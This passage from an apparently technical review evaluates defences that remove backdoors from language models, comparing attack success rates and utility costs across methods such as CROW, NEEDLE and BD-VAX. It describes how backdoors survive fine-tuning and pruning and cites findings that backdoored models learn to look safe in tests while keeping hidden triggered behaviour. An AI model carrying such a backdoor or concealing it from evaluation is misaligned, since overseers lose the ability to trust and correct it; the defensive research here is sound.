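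Such edits are harder to make precisely in an adapter than in a full model. A rank-8 adapter can write in only eight directions at each matrix, so the backdoor and the useful task have to share them. In the Qwen adapter, the squared cosine similarity between the main backdoor direction and the main direction for clean inputs averaged 0.55, compared with an expected 0.125 for two random directions in an eight-dimensional space. When the researchers adapted NEEDLE's approach to protect the clean direction, the edit lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 27.5%. NEEDLE itself protects refusal and edits the model's full output matrices, so this result does not measure its performance.

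A projection that leaves the clean direction unprotected removes the backdoor but may also remove much of the adapter's benefit. After one round of a similar two-sided projection, the model's perplexity was 23.56, compared with 24.59 with the adapter switched off. Either the projection had erased most of what the adapter had learned from its clean examples, or the adapter had added little to begin with.

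## Measuring what removal costs in ordinary performance

A repair can change a model a great deal without changing its clean accuracy. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 920 of 1,000 clean reviews correctly, and a repair corrects 50 mistakes but introduces 50 new ones. Accuracy stays at 92%, although the model now gives a different verdict on 100 reviews. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, because a correct verdict counts the same at 51% certainty as at 99%. For a model that writes text, a single accuracy figure leaves out even more, because sorting reviews is a tiny part of what people use it for.

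### What each measure detects

Researchers use the word "utility" for different measures. In *BackFlush* (2026), utility is perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and lower is better. Wang and colleagues use a grade from another language model, where higher is better, so their scores can't be compared with those in *BackFlush*.

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
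| Task accuracy | loss of the skill tested | other skills, lower confidence, changes that cancel out |
| Multiple-choice benchmark | lost knowledge in many subjects | damage to written answers |
| Perplexity | worse prediction of one kind of text | wrong or unhelpful answers |
| Graded written answers | rambling, broken or evasive answers | errors the grader overlooks |
| Harmful-response rate | lost refusals | refusal of harmless requests |
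| KL divergence | shifts in prediction on the tested prompts | whether a shift is good or bad |

A multiple-choice score usually depends on one token per question, the letter of the answer, while a written answer can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens. If a repair gives every token a 1% chance of ruining the answer, it ruins about 1% of one-letter answers but 87% of 200-token answers (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The KL divergence may still be small. If the repaired model moves 1% of its probability to a token that the original almost never chose, and scales down the rest proportionally, the divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01.

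The harmful-response rate matters because a repair can weaken refusal, as NEEDLE's developers found. But a model that refuses everything or writes gibberish also has a rate of zero, so the tester needs to include harmless requests too.

Grading a model's answers comes closest to measuring what users care about, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade only the first reply in each MT-Bench conversation, so we can't tell from their scores whether the repaired model could handle a follow-up question. They also cite MT-Bench as evidence that CodeLlama remained useful for writing code after CROW. A better test would have been the share of working programs it wrote for HumanEval, the 164 Python tasks they used to test the attack.

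Testers can measure an agent's ordinary performance by checking whether it completes its tasks. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave Qwen3-8B tools for handling files, calendars and bank accounts, and inspected the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Their defence plants a second, known backdoor, then trains the model to ignore that backdoor's trigger and complete the user's task. This reduced the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and task success fell by about four percentage points. Since the untouched model completed only 50% to 69% of the tasks, it lost roughly 6% to 8% of its original task success. Huang and colleagues also measured how often the malicious action occurred without the trigger, which may matter more than a few extra failed tasks if the action is something like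 deleting a file.

### Steering damage that multiple-choice tests missed

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and all of them differ from the originals, so a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among the other changes.

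Such a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues therefore built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in its work on detecting sleeper agents with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. They found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Steering worked better when they derived the direction from the trigger itself. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

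The random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a backdoor along with everything else. Without them, a fall in ASR could have been mistaken for evidence that the probe had found the backdoor. The result is limited to small models, steering and one set of questions. A direction that shows whether a backdoor is active may not control it, so the probes may still be useful for detection even though steering failed.

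### Low attack success with useless answers

The ASR can also miss damage. If a backdoor makes the model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a tester who searches for that exact wording will count "We are sorry. We cannot help with that" as a successful removal.

An independent replication in 2026 found this problem in two repairs from *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues. In both, the defender first scores each attention head by replacing its output on a clean prompt with its average output on triggered prompts and measuring how much more likely the attacker's reply becomes. The first repair, ablation, sets the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The second adds up those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from the hidden states at one layer.

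The replication used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the reply the attacker wanted. It tested the models on 256 prompts they had not seen in training, with and without the trigger. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. Its labels matched a human's on 256 of 280 answers.

Ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the exact-match ASR to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests, often in slightly different words. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 brought the exact-match ASR below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers were a shortened version of the same refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20, so a defender who chose the layer by ASR would have chosen the wrong one.

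To measure recovery, the replication compared good answers on triggered prompts with the number expected without a backdoor:

behavioural attack rate = 1 − (good answers after repair / good answers expected)

At the best layer, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, still 53.6% below the expected 65.63%. For Qwen, the shortfall was 72.0%.

However, this measure mixes the trigger's remaining effect with lost utility. Suppose a repair lowers the share of good answers from 74% to 37% on all prompts, triggered or not. The formula gives 50%, although the trigger no longer makes any difference. Using the repaired model's share of good answers on clean prompts as the baseline would give zero, and the tester could report the drop from 74% to 37% separately as lost utility.

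No number of ablated heads substantially weakened Qwen's backdoor without also harming its responses to clean prompts. Ablating two heads made those responses worse but left the exact-match ASR at 99.2%. Ablating four lowered the ASR to 84.4%, and ablating 32 still left it at 74.2%. Qwen also began to refuse harmless requests that contained no trigger.

These results cover one trigger, one behaviour and two models with about seven billion parameters. The poisoned training data was of poor quality and had made Qwen's ordinary answers worse, which may be why ablating a single head slightly improved them. Setting a head's output to zero is also crude, and replacing it with an average might do less damage. These limitations don't affect the objection to exact matching.

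### What CROW did to MMLU scores

The broadest evidence on how much a single alignment defence reduces ordinary performance comes from a February 2026 study by Das and colleagues. They assume that the attacker built the model and can therefore poison any amount of the training data. They used five backdoor attacks to make Llama-2-7B-Chat speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Three were the existing attacks CBA, EmbedX and VPI, the last with slanted answers from GPT-4. The other two are triggered by the topic, as VPI is, but use answers from Llama-2 and standard training methods. One uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a slanted answer to its usual one.

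They poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data, and in half the tests they joined the slanted answer to a normal one. This gave 240 combinations, 48 for each attack. They then applied CROW with its published settings, measured accuracy on MMLU (57 subjects), and did the same with CleanGen. The unpoisoned model scored 0.46. The table averages the individual results for each attack.

| Attack | MMLU before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
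|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

(The study prints averages of about 0.24 for SFT and DPO after CleanGen. These must be errors, since every individual result lies between 0.44 and 0.48.)

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. After CROW, the DPO models scored barely above that, except for one that scored 0.11. A score so far below chance suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. This and lost knowledge both lower a multiple-choice score, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart.

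The loss in ordinary performance did not always come with protection against the backdoor. GPT-5-nano graded the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the unpoisoned model scored 0.13. For hostile VPI backdoors trained on joined answers, CROW lowered average negativity only from 0.48 to 0.44. In the version aimed at Biden with fully poisoned data, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

Das and colleagues suggest that the weights that learned the bias had also learned something useful, so CROW damaged both by changing those weights. They point out that some of the SFT and DPO models scored above 0.46 with CleanGen. CleanGen takes its replacement tokens from the unpoisoned model, so they argue that any improvement over that model must come from the backdoor training. They say this explanation needs further study.

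Their own figures cast some doubt on this explanation. An improvement from backdoor training should also have appeared without any defence, but the undefended SFT and DPO models averaged 0.43 and 0.40, below the unpoisoned model. The comparison also doesn't include an unpoisoned model repaired with CROW, so much of the loss could occur in any model CROW is applied to. The differences between attacks are better evidence that the backdoor itself matters, since CROW lowered scores by about four points after CBA and about twelve after DPO. All these results come from the ageing Llama-2 family and one benchmark. CleanGen avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy, but it keeps two models in memory.

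### Where the cost comes from

Removal lowers ordinary performance partly because useful behaviour and the backdoor share components. Head alignment without a repair step reduced accuracy by up to 10.7 points, which Jin and colleagues attribute to task information in the suspicious heads. Applying the same defence to an unpoisoned model helps test this explanation. If a poisoned model loses eight points and an otherwise identical unpoisoned model loses six, the backdoor can account for only about two of the eight.

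Making heads or layers more alike can harm ordinary performance even if none of them carries a backdoor. For example, a head that links each adjective to its noun can tell "good film, bad book" from "bad film, good book". If every head instead spreads its attention evenly, each passes on an average over the same four words, and the model can distinguish the phrases only by using whatever information about word order the hidden states already contain. CROW creates a similar risk across layers, since a layer that hardly changes the hidden state contributes little to the computation. A tester can look for this loss of variety by comparing how similar the heads or layers are on clean text before and after the repair.

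Further training can also make the model forget some of what it knew, especially if the clean set is small. Min and colleagues name overfitting to the clean data as one reason why fine-tuning sometimes fails. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) suggests how much extra rounds of training can lower performance. Its method, like the defence tested on agents, plants a known backdoor and then removes it. In an already trained model with a BadNets backdoor, planting the extra backdoor lowered the utility score from 4.56 to 3.46, and removing it raised the score only to 3.99. When both backdoors were already present after the original training, the final score was 4.56. The final ASRs were almost the same, 1.5% and 1.0%, so comparing ASR alone would have missed the difference in utility.

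Comparing alignment with plain fine-tuning on the same examples shows how much of the performance loss comes from alignment and how much from further training. In Mistral 7B with refusal backdoors, fine-tuning lowered the mean MT-Bench score by 0.07 points, and CROW lowered it by 0.57 points more than fine-tuning did.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

Most alignment defences have a setting for strength, such as β in NAD or α in CROW. Running a defence at several strengths and plotting utility against ASR gives a trade-off curve. In an invented example, a model starts with an ASR of 95% and gives good answers to 80% of clean prompts.

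| Strength | Defence A: ASR | Defence A: good answers | Defence B: ASR | Defence B: good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 79% | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 15% | 77% | 5% | 66% |
| 4 | 5% | 74% | 2% | 60% |
| 8 | 1% | 62% | 0% | 45% |

Strength settings are not comparable between methods, so A and B should be compared at the same ASR. B's ASR is 5% at strength 2, where A's is 15%, but A also reaches 5% at strength 4. At 5% ASR, A gives good answers to 74% of clean prompts and B to 66%. On 10,000 ordinary requests, B would therefore give 800 fewer good answers than A.

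The curve also shows how much ordinary performance is lost in removing the last few points of ASR. Moving A from strength 4 to 8 prevents four successes in every 100 triggered prompts and loses twelve good answers in every 100 clean ones. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the stronger setting prevents 0.04 attacks and loses 1,200 good answers per 10,000 requests. It is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 30,000 times as much harm as a lost answer, which might be true for an agent with access to a bank account.

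The CROW paper reports enough figures to plot a small trade-off curve. On CodeLlama-7B, it tests both cosine similarity and KL divergence for comparing neighbouring layers.

| Comparison between layers | α | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 5.5 | 0.87% | 3.95 |
| Cosine | 7 | 0% | 3.50 |
| Cosine | 11 | 0% | 3.23 |
| KL divergence | 0.1 | 1.35% | 3.77 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 | 0.67% | 3.73 |
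| KL divergence | 1 | 0% | 3.66 |
| KL divergence | 5.5 | 0% | 3.29 |

Among the settings in the table that reached an ASR of zero, KL divergence had the best score, 3.66 against 3.50 for cosine similarity, although cosine similarity scored higher when both used an α of 5.5 (3.95 against 3.29). The comparison at zero ASR also depends on the size of the change that CROW makes to the input embeddings during training. The cosine rows use 0.1, but with 0.5 and an α of 5.5, cosine similarity also reached an ASR of zero and scored 3.88. A fair curve therefore has to vary every setting that affects strength, not α alone. Min and colleagues prefer cosine similarity partly because it tolerates a larger α, but a larger α is not an advantage in itself. Their choice of cosine similarity at 5.5 is still reasonable, since an ASR of 0.87% on a test of at most 164 tasks amounts to about one program.

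At least for steering, measuring a few points on the curve is not enough to predict the rest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A vector that harmlessly suppresses a backdoor at one strength could therefore do something unrelated at twice that strength.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure utility at each strength of the defence, but not the attack success rate. The developers of a defence can measure both, and should report the attack success rate that remains if a defender raises the strength until utility has fallen by, for instance, two points.

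### What a fair report of a defence contains

A fair report gives results for triggered and clean prompts separately. For triggered prompts, it counts paraphrases of the attacker's reply as successful attacks and states how many answers are good. For clean prompts, if the model writes text, it includes a test of written answers in addition to any benchmark, and checks refusals on both harmful and harmless requests.

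To interpret a repaired model's scores, evaluators can compare them with those of four other models: the backdoored model before repair, the backdoored model after plain fine-tuning on the data used for the repair, an unpoisoned model, and an unpoisoned model that has gone through the defence. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. For example, *Backdoor Collapse* reports a gain of 0.53 points for Locphylax relative to the poisoned models, so some of that gain may be recovery from the attack.

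The tests should also vary the attack. Kim and colleagues used two model families, three kinds of behaviour and two types of trigger, and planted backdoors both through adapters and by training all the weights. Results for individual settings matter as much as the average, because a defender depends on the result for one particular model.

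## Comparison with removal by fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning is the simplest repair a defender can try because it needs only ordinary examples and standard training code, but it often leaves the backdoor working. Most alignment methods also include some fine-tuning, so they are hard to judge without knowing what fine-tuning alone would have achieved.

### Why ordinary examples leave the backdoor in place

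Suppose a classifier's score for the attacker's label includes a term w × f, where f is an activation that becomes large when the trigger is present, and w is the weight that links it to the label. With the usual training loss, the gradient for w is

(p − y) × f

where p is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label, and y is 1 if that label is correct and 0 if it is not. On a clean negative review, f might be 0.01 and p might be 0.02, which gives a gradient of 0.0002. If the same review contains the trigger, f might be 1 and p 0.98, which gives 0.98. One triggered review with its correct label would push against the link as hard as 4,900 clean ones.

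Fine-tuning on more clean data doesn't remove the backdoors. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) trained backdoored language models on clean web text for 20 large steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

How much fine-tuning helps depends on the trigger. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of poisoned Llama-2 7B and Qwen3-8B models on 128 clean instructions. The table gives the ASR for each trigger, averaged over the two models and two behaviours (insults and refusals).

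| Trigger | Before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The token "cf" | 65% | 54% |
| A fixed sentence | 88% | 82% |
| A rare sentence form | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 67% | 15% |

The last row probably differs because ordinary instructions resemble GPT-4o's style enough to set off the backdoor, so fine-tuning on clean examples trains against it. Llama-2 with the style-triggered refusal backdoor gave good answers to only 16.5% of clean prompts, compared with 57.8% for a model trained on clean data.

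*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the standard reference for backdoors that survive further training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors in that study persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. This makes sense if the provoking inputs resemble the trigger without containing it, because a model can then reduce its training loss by reserving the bad behaviour for the exact trigger.

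### Why LoRA adapters forget even less

The problem is often worse when the backdoor is in frozen weights and the defender trains only a new LoRA adapter. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that this is mainly because the adapter's update is too small and points in the wrong directions. Researchers usually blame the adapter's low rank instead.

They measure the size of a matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Let W be the frozen weights and s × BA the adapter's update, where s is a fixed scaling factor. For a linear classifier, the correct label wins on a triggered input if

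s > [ b / (c − t) ] × (size of W / size of BA)

where b is how strongly the frozen weights favour the attacker's label when the trigger is present, c is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean text, and t is how much the trigger can weaken that support. Suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.6, t is 0.1, and the sizes are 20 and 0.5. Then s must exceed 40. The adapters that Kim and colleagues trained for their tests of NEEDLE used an s of 2.

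The formula is correct if b is the backdoor's exact strength. Luong and Chen assume only that the strength is at least b, which is not enough, since a stronger backdoor would need a larger s.

Their measurements fit the argument. In BERT and RoBERTa, the updates were far smaller than the frozen weights in every layer. One reason is that the adapter had little to learn, since a BERT model poisoned on film reviews already classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before further training. As the researchers enlarged the update to a LLaMA model after training, the ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, as expected from the threshold. Clean accuracy also fell at the largest scale, 128.

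The next table shows the ASR after training on clean data for three tasks, averaged over three models and two triggers ("mn" and a fixed sentence).

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 36% | 98% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 55% | 96% |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 100% | 100% |

The CoLA row is hard to interpret because a model without a backdoor might also give the attacker's target label. That target was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in CoLA, and inserting "mn" does make a sentence ungrammatical.

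Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, makes three changes to LoRA. During training it randomly switches off 10% of the frozen weights, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the adapter's directions and those of the frozen weights. After training, it enlarges each layer's update to the size of that layer's frozen weights. On SST-2, RoRA lowered the mean ASR to 9%, with a mean accuracy of 94.0% compared with 94.7% for LoRA. Most of the reduction in ASR came from switching off weights. This change alone lowered the ASR of the sentence trigger in LLaMA from 100% to 13%, while the overlap penalty alone left it at 98%. RoRA therefore removes much of the backdoor and does not require knowing the trigger, aligning activations or choosing heads.

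### Fine-pruning, flatter minima and overwriting

Defenders can also strengthen fine-tuning by pruning the model first. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes the remaining network. This completely disabled most of the backdoors that aimed for a particular label. On traffic signs, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, it lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 29%.

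An attacker who expects pruning can move the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use. Against such an attacker, the traffic-sign ASR fell from 90% to 37%, and plain fine-tuning worked as well as fine-pruning. The gradient formula explains this result, because ordinary training can change neurons that are active on clean images. Pruning is useful against the simpler attack, whose neurons stay inactive on clean images and receive almost no gradient.

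Sharpness-aware fine-tuning looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. If L(w) is the loss on clean examples and r is the size of the disturbance, it minimises

the largest value of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w is 3.01. The ordinary gradient is 0.02, but after a shift of 0.1 it is 0.22, so the weights move eleven times as far. A model that already does well on clean data has little left to learn from it, and the larger updates partly solve this problem.

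*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced FT-SAM and tested it on image classifiers. One attack, which used a different trigger for each image, had an attack success rate of 68.53% before any defense. Plain fine-tuning lowered this to 66.97%, fine-pruning to 20.81% and FT-SAM to 1.47%, while NAD, the distillation method, raised it to 84.92%. FT-SAM's accuracy was 93.31%, slightly above NAD's 93.13%. FT-SAM was less effective in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on traffic signs.

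A defender who knows the trigger can use a more direct method called overwriting, which *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) introduced for models that write text. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. In the gradient formula, both f and p − y are then large. If the trigger is unknown, the same paper's SANDE method learns an artificial prompt that has the trigger's effect, then overwrites the response to that prompt. BEEAR does something similar with hidden states.

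### Unlearning one trigger can suppress others

Overwriting would be more useful if removing one known backdoor also removed unknown ones. In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues reported that this sometimes happens. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. A three-word trigger such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" made the model switch to French or German, sound positive or negative, write only in capitals or lower case, or say its name was Bob or Alice.

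They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the original continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on text with no triggers did not suppress it, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the effect. Ordinary performance barely changed, with MMLU scores between 62.1 and 62.7 after the removals and 62.8 after training without triggers.

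To explain which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifts the activations of every attention head and MLP layer on text containing a given trigger. They compared two removals by adding up the absolute differences between these shifts. For example, if directly removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a second removal that shifts them by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.1. One that shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.1. The smaller the distance, the more the second removal should weaken the French backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and the remaining attack success rate (ASR) was about 0.93, and the ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold.

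That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes many steps from the same training runs, and both distance and ASR tend to fall as a run proceeds. The measure also ignores direction, so it treats two removals as identical if they push a component equally far in opposite directions. A defender could not use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because the comparison requires first removing that backdoor directly.

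Suppression spread further when the learning rate was higher and when more samples contained the known trigger. It also reached backdoors planted at a different stage of training. In the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing a language backdoor planted during pretraining weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, and vice versa.

The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors mostly survived the removal of other types. This matters because many harmful backdoors also produce a fixed text, such as a set refusal or a particular shell command. All the main triggers were phrases of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such phrase. Only one test used a different form of trigger, a row of ten owl emojis that produced positive text. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened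 the French one.

Kim and Lee's defence, MB-Defense, also relies on known triggers to remove unknown ones. The defender adds four triggers with nonsense answers to the training data, then trains the model to answer normally when they appear. Across sixteen combinations of model, attack and behaviour, the mean ASR was about 1%, compared with 60% after clean fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, however, 79.8% of answers to clean prompts were good, compared with 84.9% after clean fine-tuning. The defender must also control the original instruction tuning, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use the method.

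### NEEDLE's benchmark

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwriting, CROW and BD-VAX on six backdoors in each of two models. The backdoors made the models produce insults, refuse harmless requests or include a secret key in code, and each behavior was tested with two triggers, "BadMagic" and a year. A negative capability loss means that capability improved, and the change in harmful answers is in percentage points.

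| Model and defence | Mean ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| Overwriting | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 99.08% | – | – | – |
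| Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| Overwriting | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |
| NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |

NEEDLE changes the models far less than the other methods do. However, part of the difference in KL divergence comes from useful changes, because fine-tuning on clean answers restored some of the benchmark performance that the models had lost in the attacks.

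CROW's capability loss on Gemma was largely in following instructions. The average score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a required length, fell from 71.2% to 43.1%, while MMLU fell only from 57.0% to 55.2%.

Averaging over the six backdoors hides large differences between behaviours. The next table gives the mean ASR for the two triggers in each group.

| Model and behaviour | Clean fine-tuning | Overwriting | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
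|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insults | 11.25% | 0% | 0.75% | 7.75% | 1.75% |
| Gemma, refusals | 100% | 0.5% | 13% | 84% | 3.25% |
| Gemma, secret key | 96.5% | 87.75% | 1.25% | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen, insults | 1.75% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen, refusals | 95.75% | 0.5% | 93% | 28.75% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, secret key | 98.75% | 87.75% | 91.25% | 53.5% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning mostly removed the insult backdoors, so an alignment method tested only on those would have had little room to do better than fine-tuning. The refusal backdoors were harder to remove, perhaps because the attackers' training data for them was three times as large and included many ordinary answers and refusals. Those examples may have taught the model to react only to the right combination of trigger and request.

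Overwriting had a lower ASR than NEEDLE for both insults and refusals, and its poor average comes entirely from the secret-key backdoors. Those backdoors required both the trigger and a request for code. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's direction but general instructions for overwriting. The attacker had already trained the model to answer triggered requests normally if they did not involve code, so overwriting on general instructions mostly trained the model to do what it already did, and did little to weaken the backdoor. Overwriting with coding prompts would have been a fairer comparison and might have worked much better.

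Overwriting weakened refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen with the year-triggered refusal backdoor, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.2% to 18.7% after overwriting and to 2.9% after NEEDLE. When the trigger is known, NEEDLE's clearest advantage over overwriting is therefore that it damages safety less, while its advantage in ASR is uncertain.

### BD-VAX's benchmark

Li and Kim compared BD-VAX with other methods that need neither the trigger nor a clean model. The table gives the mean ASR of five refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, first when the defender can change all the weights and then when they can change only the backdoored adapter.

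| Defence | All weights | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.01% | 82.01% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 82.66% | 52.34% |
| Pruning | 65.81% | 79.78% |
| CROW | 51.40% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 45.64% | 65.36% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 43.56% | – |
| BD-VAX | 6.67% | 10.76% |

BD-VAX did much better than the other methods here. Rounding the weights, which involves no training, did slightly better than CROW and fine-pruning. BD-VAX was less effective on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, where it left an attack success rate of 26.46% when it could change all the weights.

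The utility tests covered a different backdoor, BadNets sentiment steering, so the next table gives the ASR for that backdoor as well. All the defences could change the full set of weights. The benchmark column averages the ten individual scores. (The averages that Li and Kim print for BD-VAX are about a point too low for the scores they list.)

| Model | ASR | Ten benchmarks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
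| Unpoisoned | – | 59.97 | 6.27 |
| Backdoored | 59.30% | 56.25 | 3.52 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 60.00% | 58.26 | 5.76 |
| Pruning | 36.30% | 54.33 | 2.83 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 31.50% | 57.83 | 3.25 |
| CROW | 21.11% | 57.38 | 5.54 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.59% | 59.01 | 5.32 |
| BD-VAX | 2.51% | 57.82 | 5.68 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the quality of written answers but had no effect on the backdoor. BD-VAX scored nearly as well as fine-tuning on MT-Bench and had a much lower ASR. All four methods that included training on clean examples scored above 5 on MT-Bench, while the two without it scored below the backdoored model. Much of the four methods' improvement over the backdoored model therefore probably comes from fine-tuning.

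### Why results for the same method disagree

After CROW was applied, refusal backdoors in Llama-2 7B had a mean attack success rate of 4.72% in CROW's developers' tests and 51.40% in Li and Kim's, although both groups used the same five types of attack. The results for BadNets were close, at 19.63% and 21.93%, but the other four attacks averaged about 1% and 59% in the two sets of tests.

The learning rate is one likely cause. CROW's developers trained an adapter at a rate of 0.001, five to ten times the usual rate. Li and Kim found that CROW worked much less well at ordinary adapter rates, and that plain fine-tuning at 0.001 on the same data also lowered the ASR significantly, but they give no figures for these two tests. In Li and Kim's main comparison, every method that changed all the weights trained at 0.00001. In NEEDLE's benchmark, CROW kept its high rate of 0.001, while clean fine-tuning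 and overwriting ran at 0.0002. CROW's lead over fine-tuning on Gemma may therefore be due as much to the learning rate as to alignment. However, the benchmark also used a penalty strength of 5.5 for CROW on refusals, half the value CROW's developers had used, so the comparison does not favour CROW in every respect.

Fine-tuning an adapter can mean training a new one or continuing to train a poisoned one. Luong and Chen added a new adapter to frozen, poisoned weights and found less forgetting than with full fine-tuning. Li and Kim continued training the poisoned adapter, at a learning rate 20 times higher than for the full weights, and found more. The first test applies to a poisoned base model, and the second to a poisoned adapter that someone has downloaded.

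BD-VAX did much worse in NEEDLE's benchmark than in its own, leaving an ASR of 84% for refusals in Gemma. Kim and colleagues used the setting that Li and Kim had chosen for Llama-2, 35% of MLP channels, although the best setting varies between models. Their synthetic backdoors also had different target answers from the real ones. If none of the synthetic targets was a refusal, the failure would be expected, because the channels that BD-VAX finds transfer poorly from one behaviour to another.

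The clean examples used for fine-tuning vary in number and relevance. Fine-tuning used 100 instructions in NEEDLE's benchmark and 200 in BD-VAX's, while Luong and Chen trained on data for the task itself. A hundred general instructions may restore fluent answers without including any request that could trigger a coding backdoor.

In both benchmarks, the researchers' own method had the lowest mean ASR. This could happen even if they tried to be fair, because developers know how to adjust their own method and usually run the others with default settings.

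### What alignment adds to fine-tuning

The best test of an alignment term is to train twice with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, once with the term and once without. Few papers do this. NAD's lead over fine-tuning shrank to 0.6 points when fine-tuning was given a similar amount of training, and the head-alignment paper's fine-tuning baseline barely changed the suspicious heads. The strongest evidence for alignment comes from distillation with a small clean teacher, where matching hidden states accounted for nearly all of the effect. *LoRA-Patch* and NEEDLE involve no fine-tuning, so a defender can compare them directly with fine-tuning.

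The first five rows of the table below come from NEEDLE's benchmark and are comparable with each other. In these rows, Gemma's figure comes before Qwen's. Results marked with an asterisk come from other models, attacks and tests, so they are not directly comparable with those rows or with one another.

| Method | What the defender needs | Remaining ASR | Cost in ordinary performance | Computation |
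|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 100 clean examples | 69% / 65% | no loss of capability | about 60 training steps |
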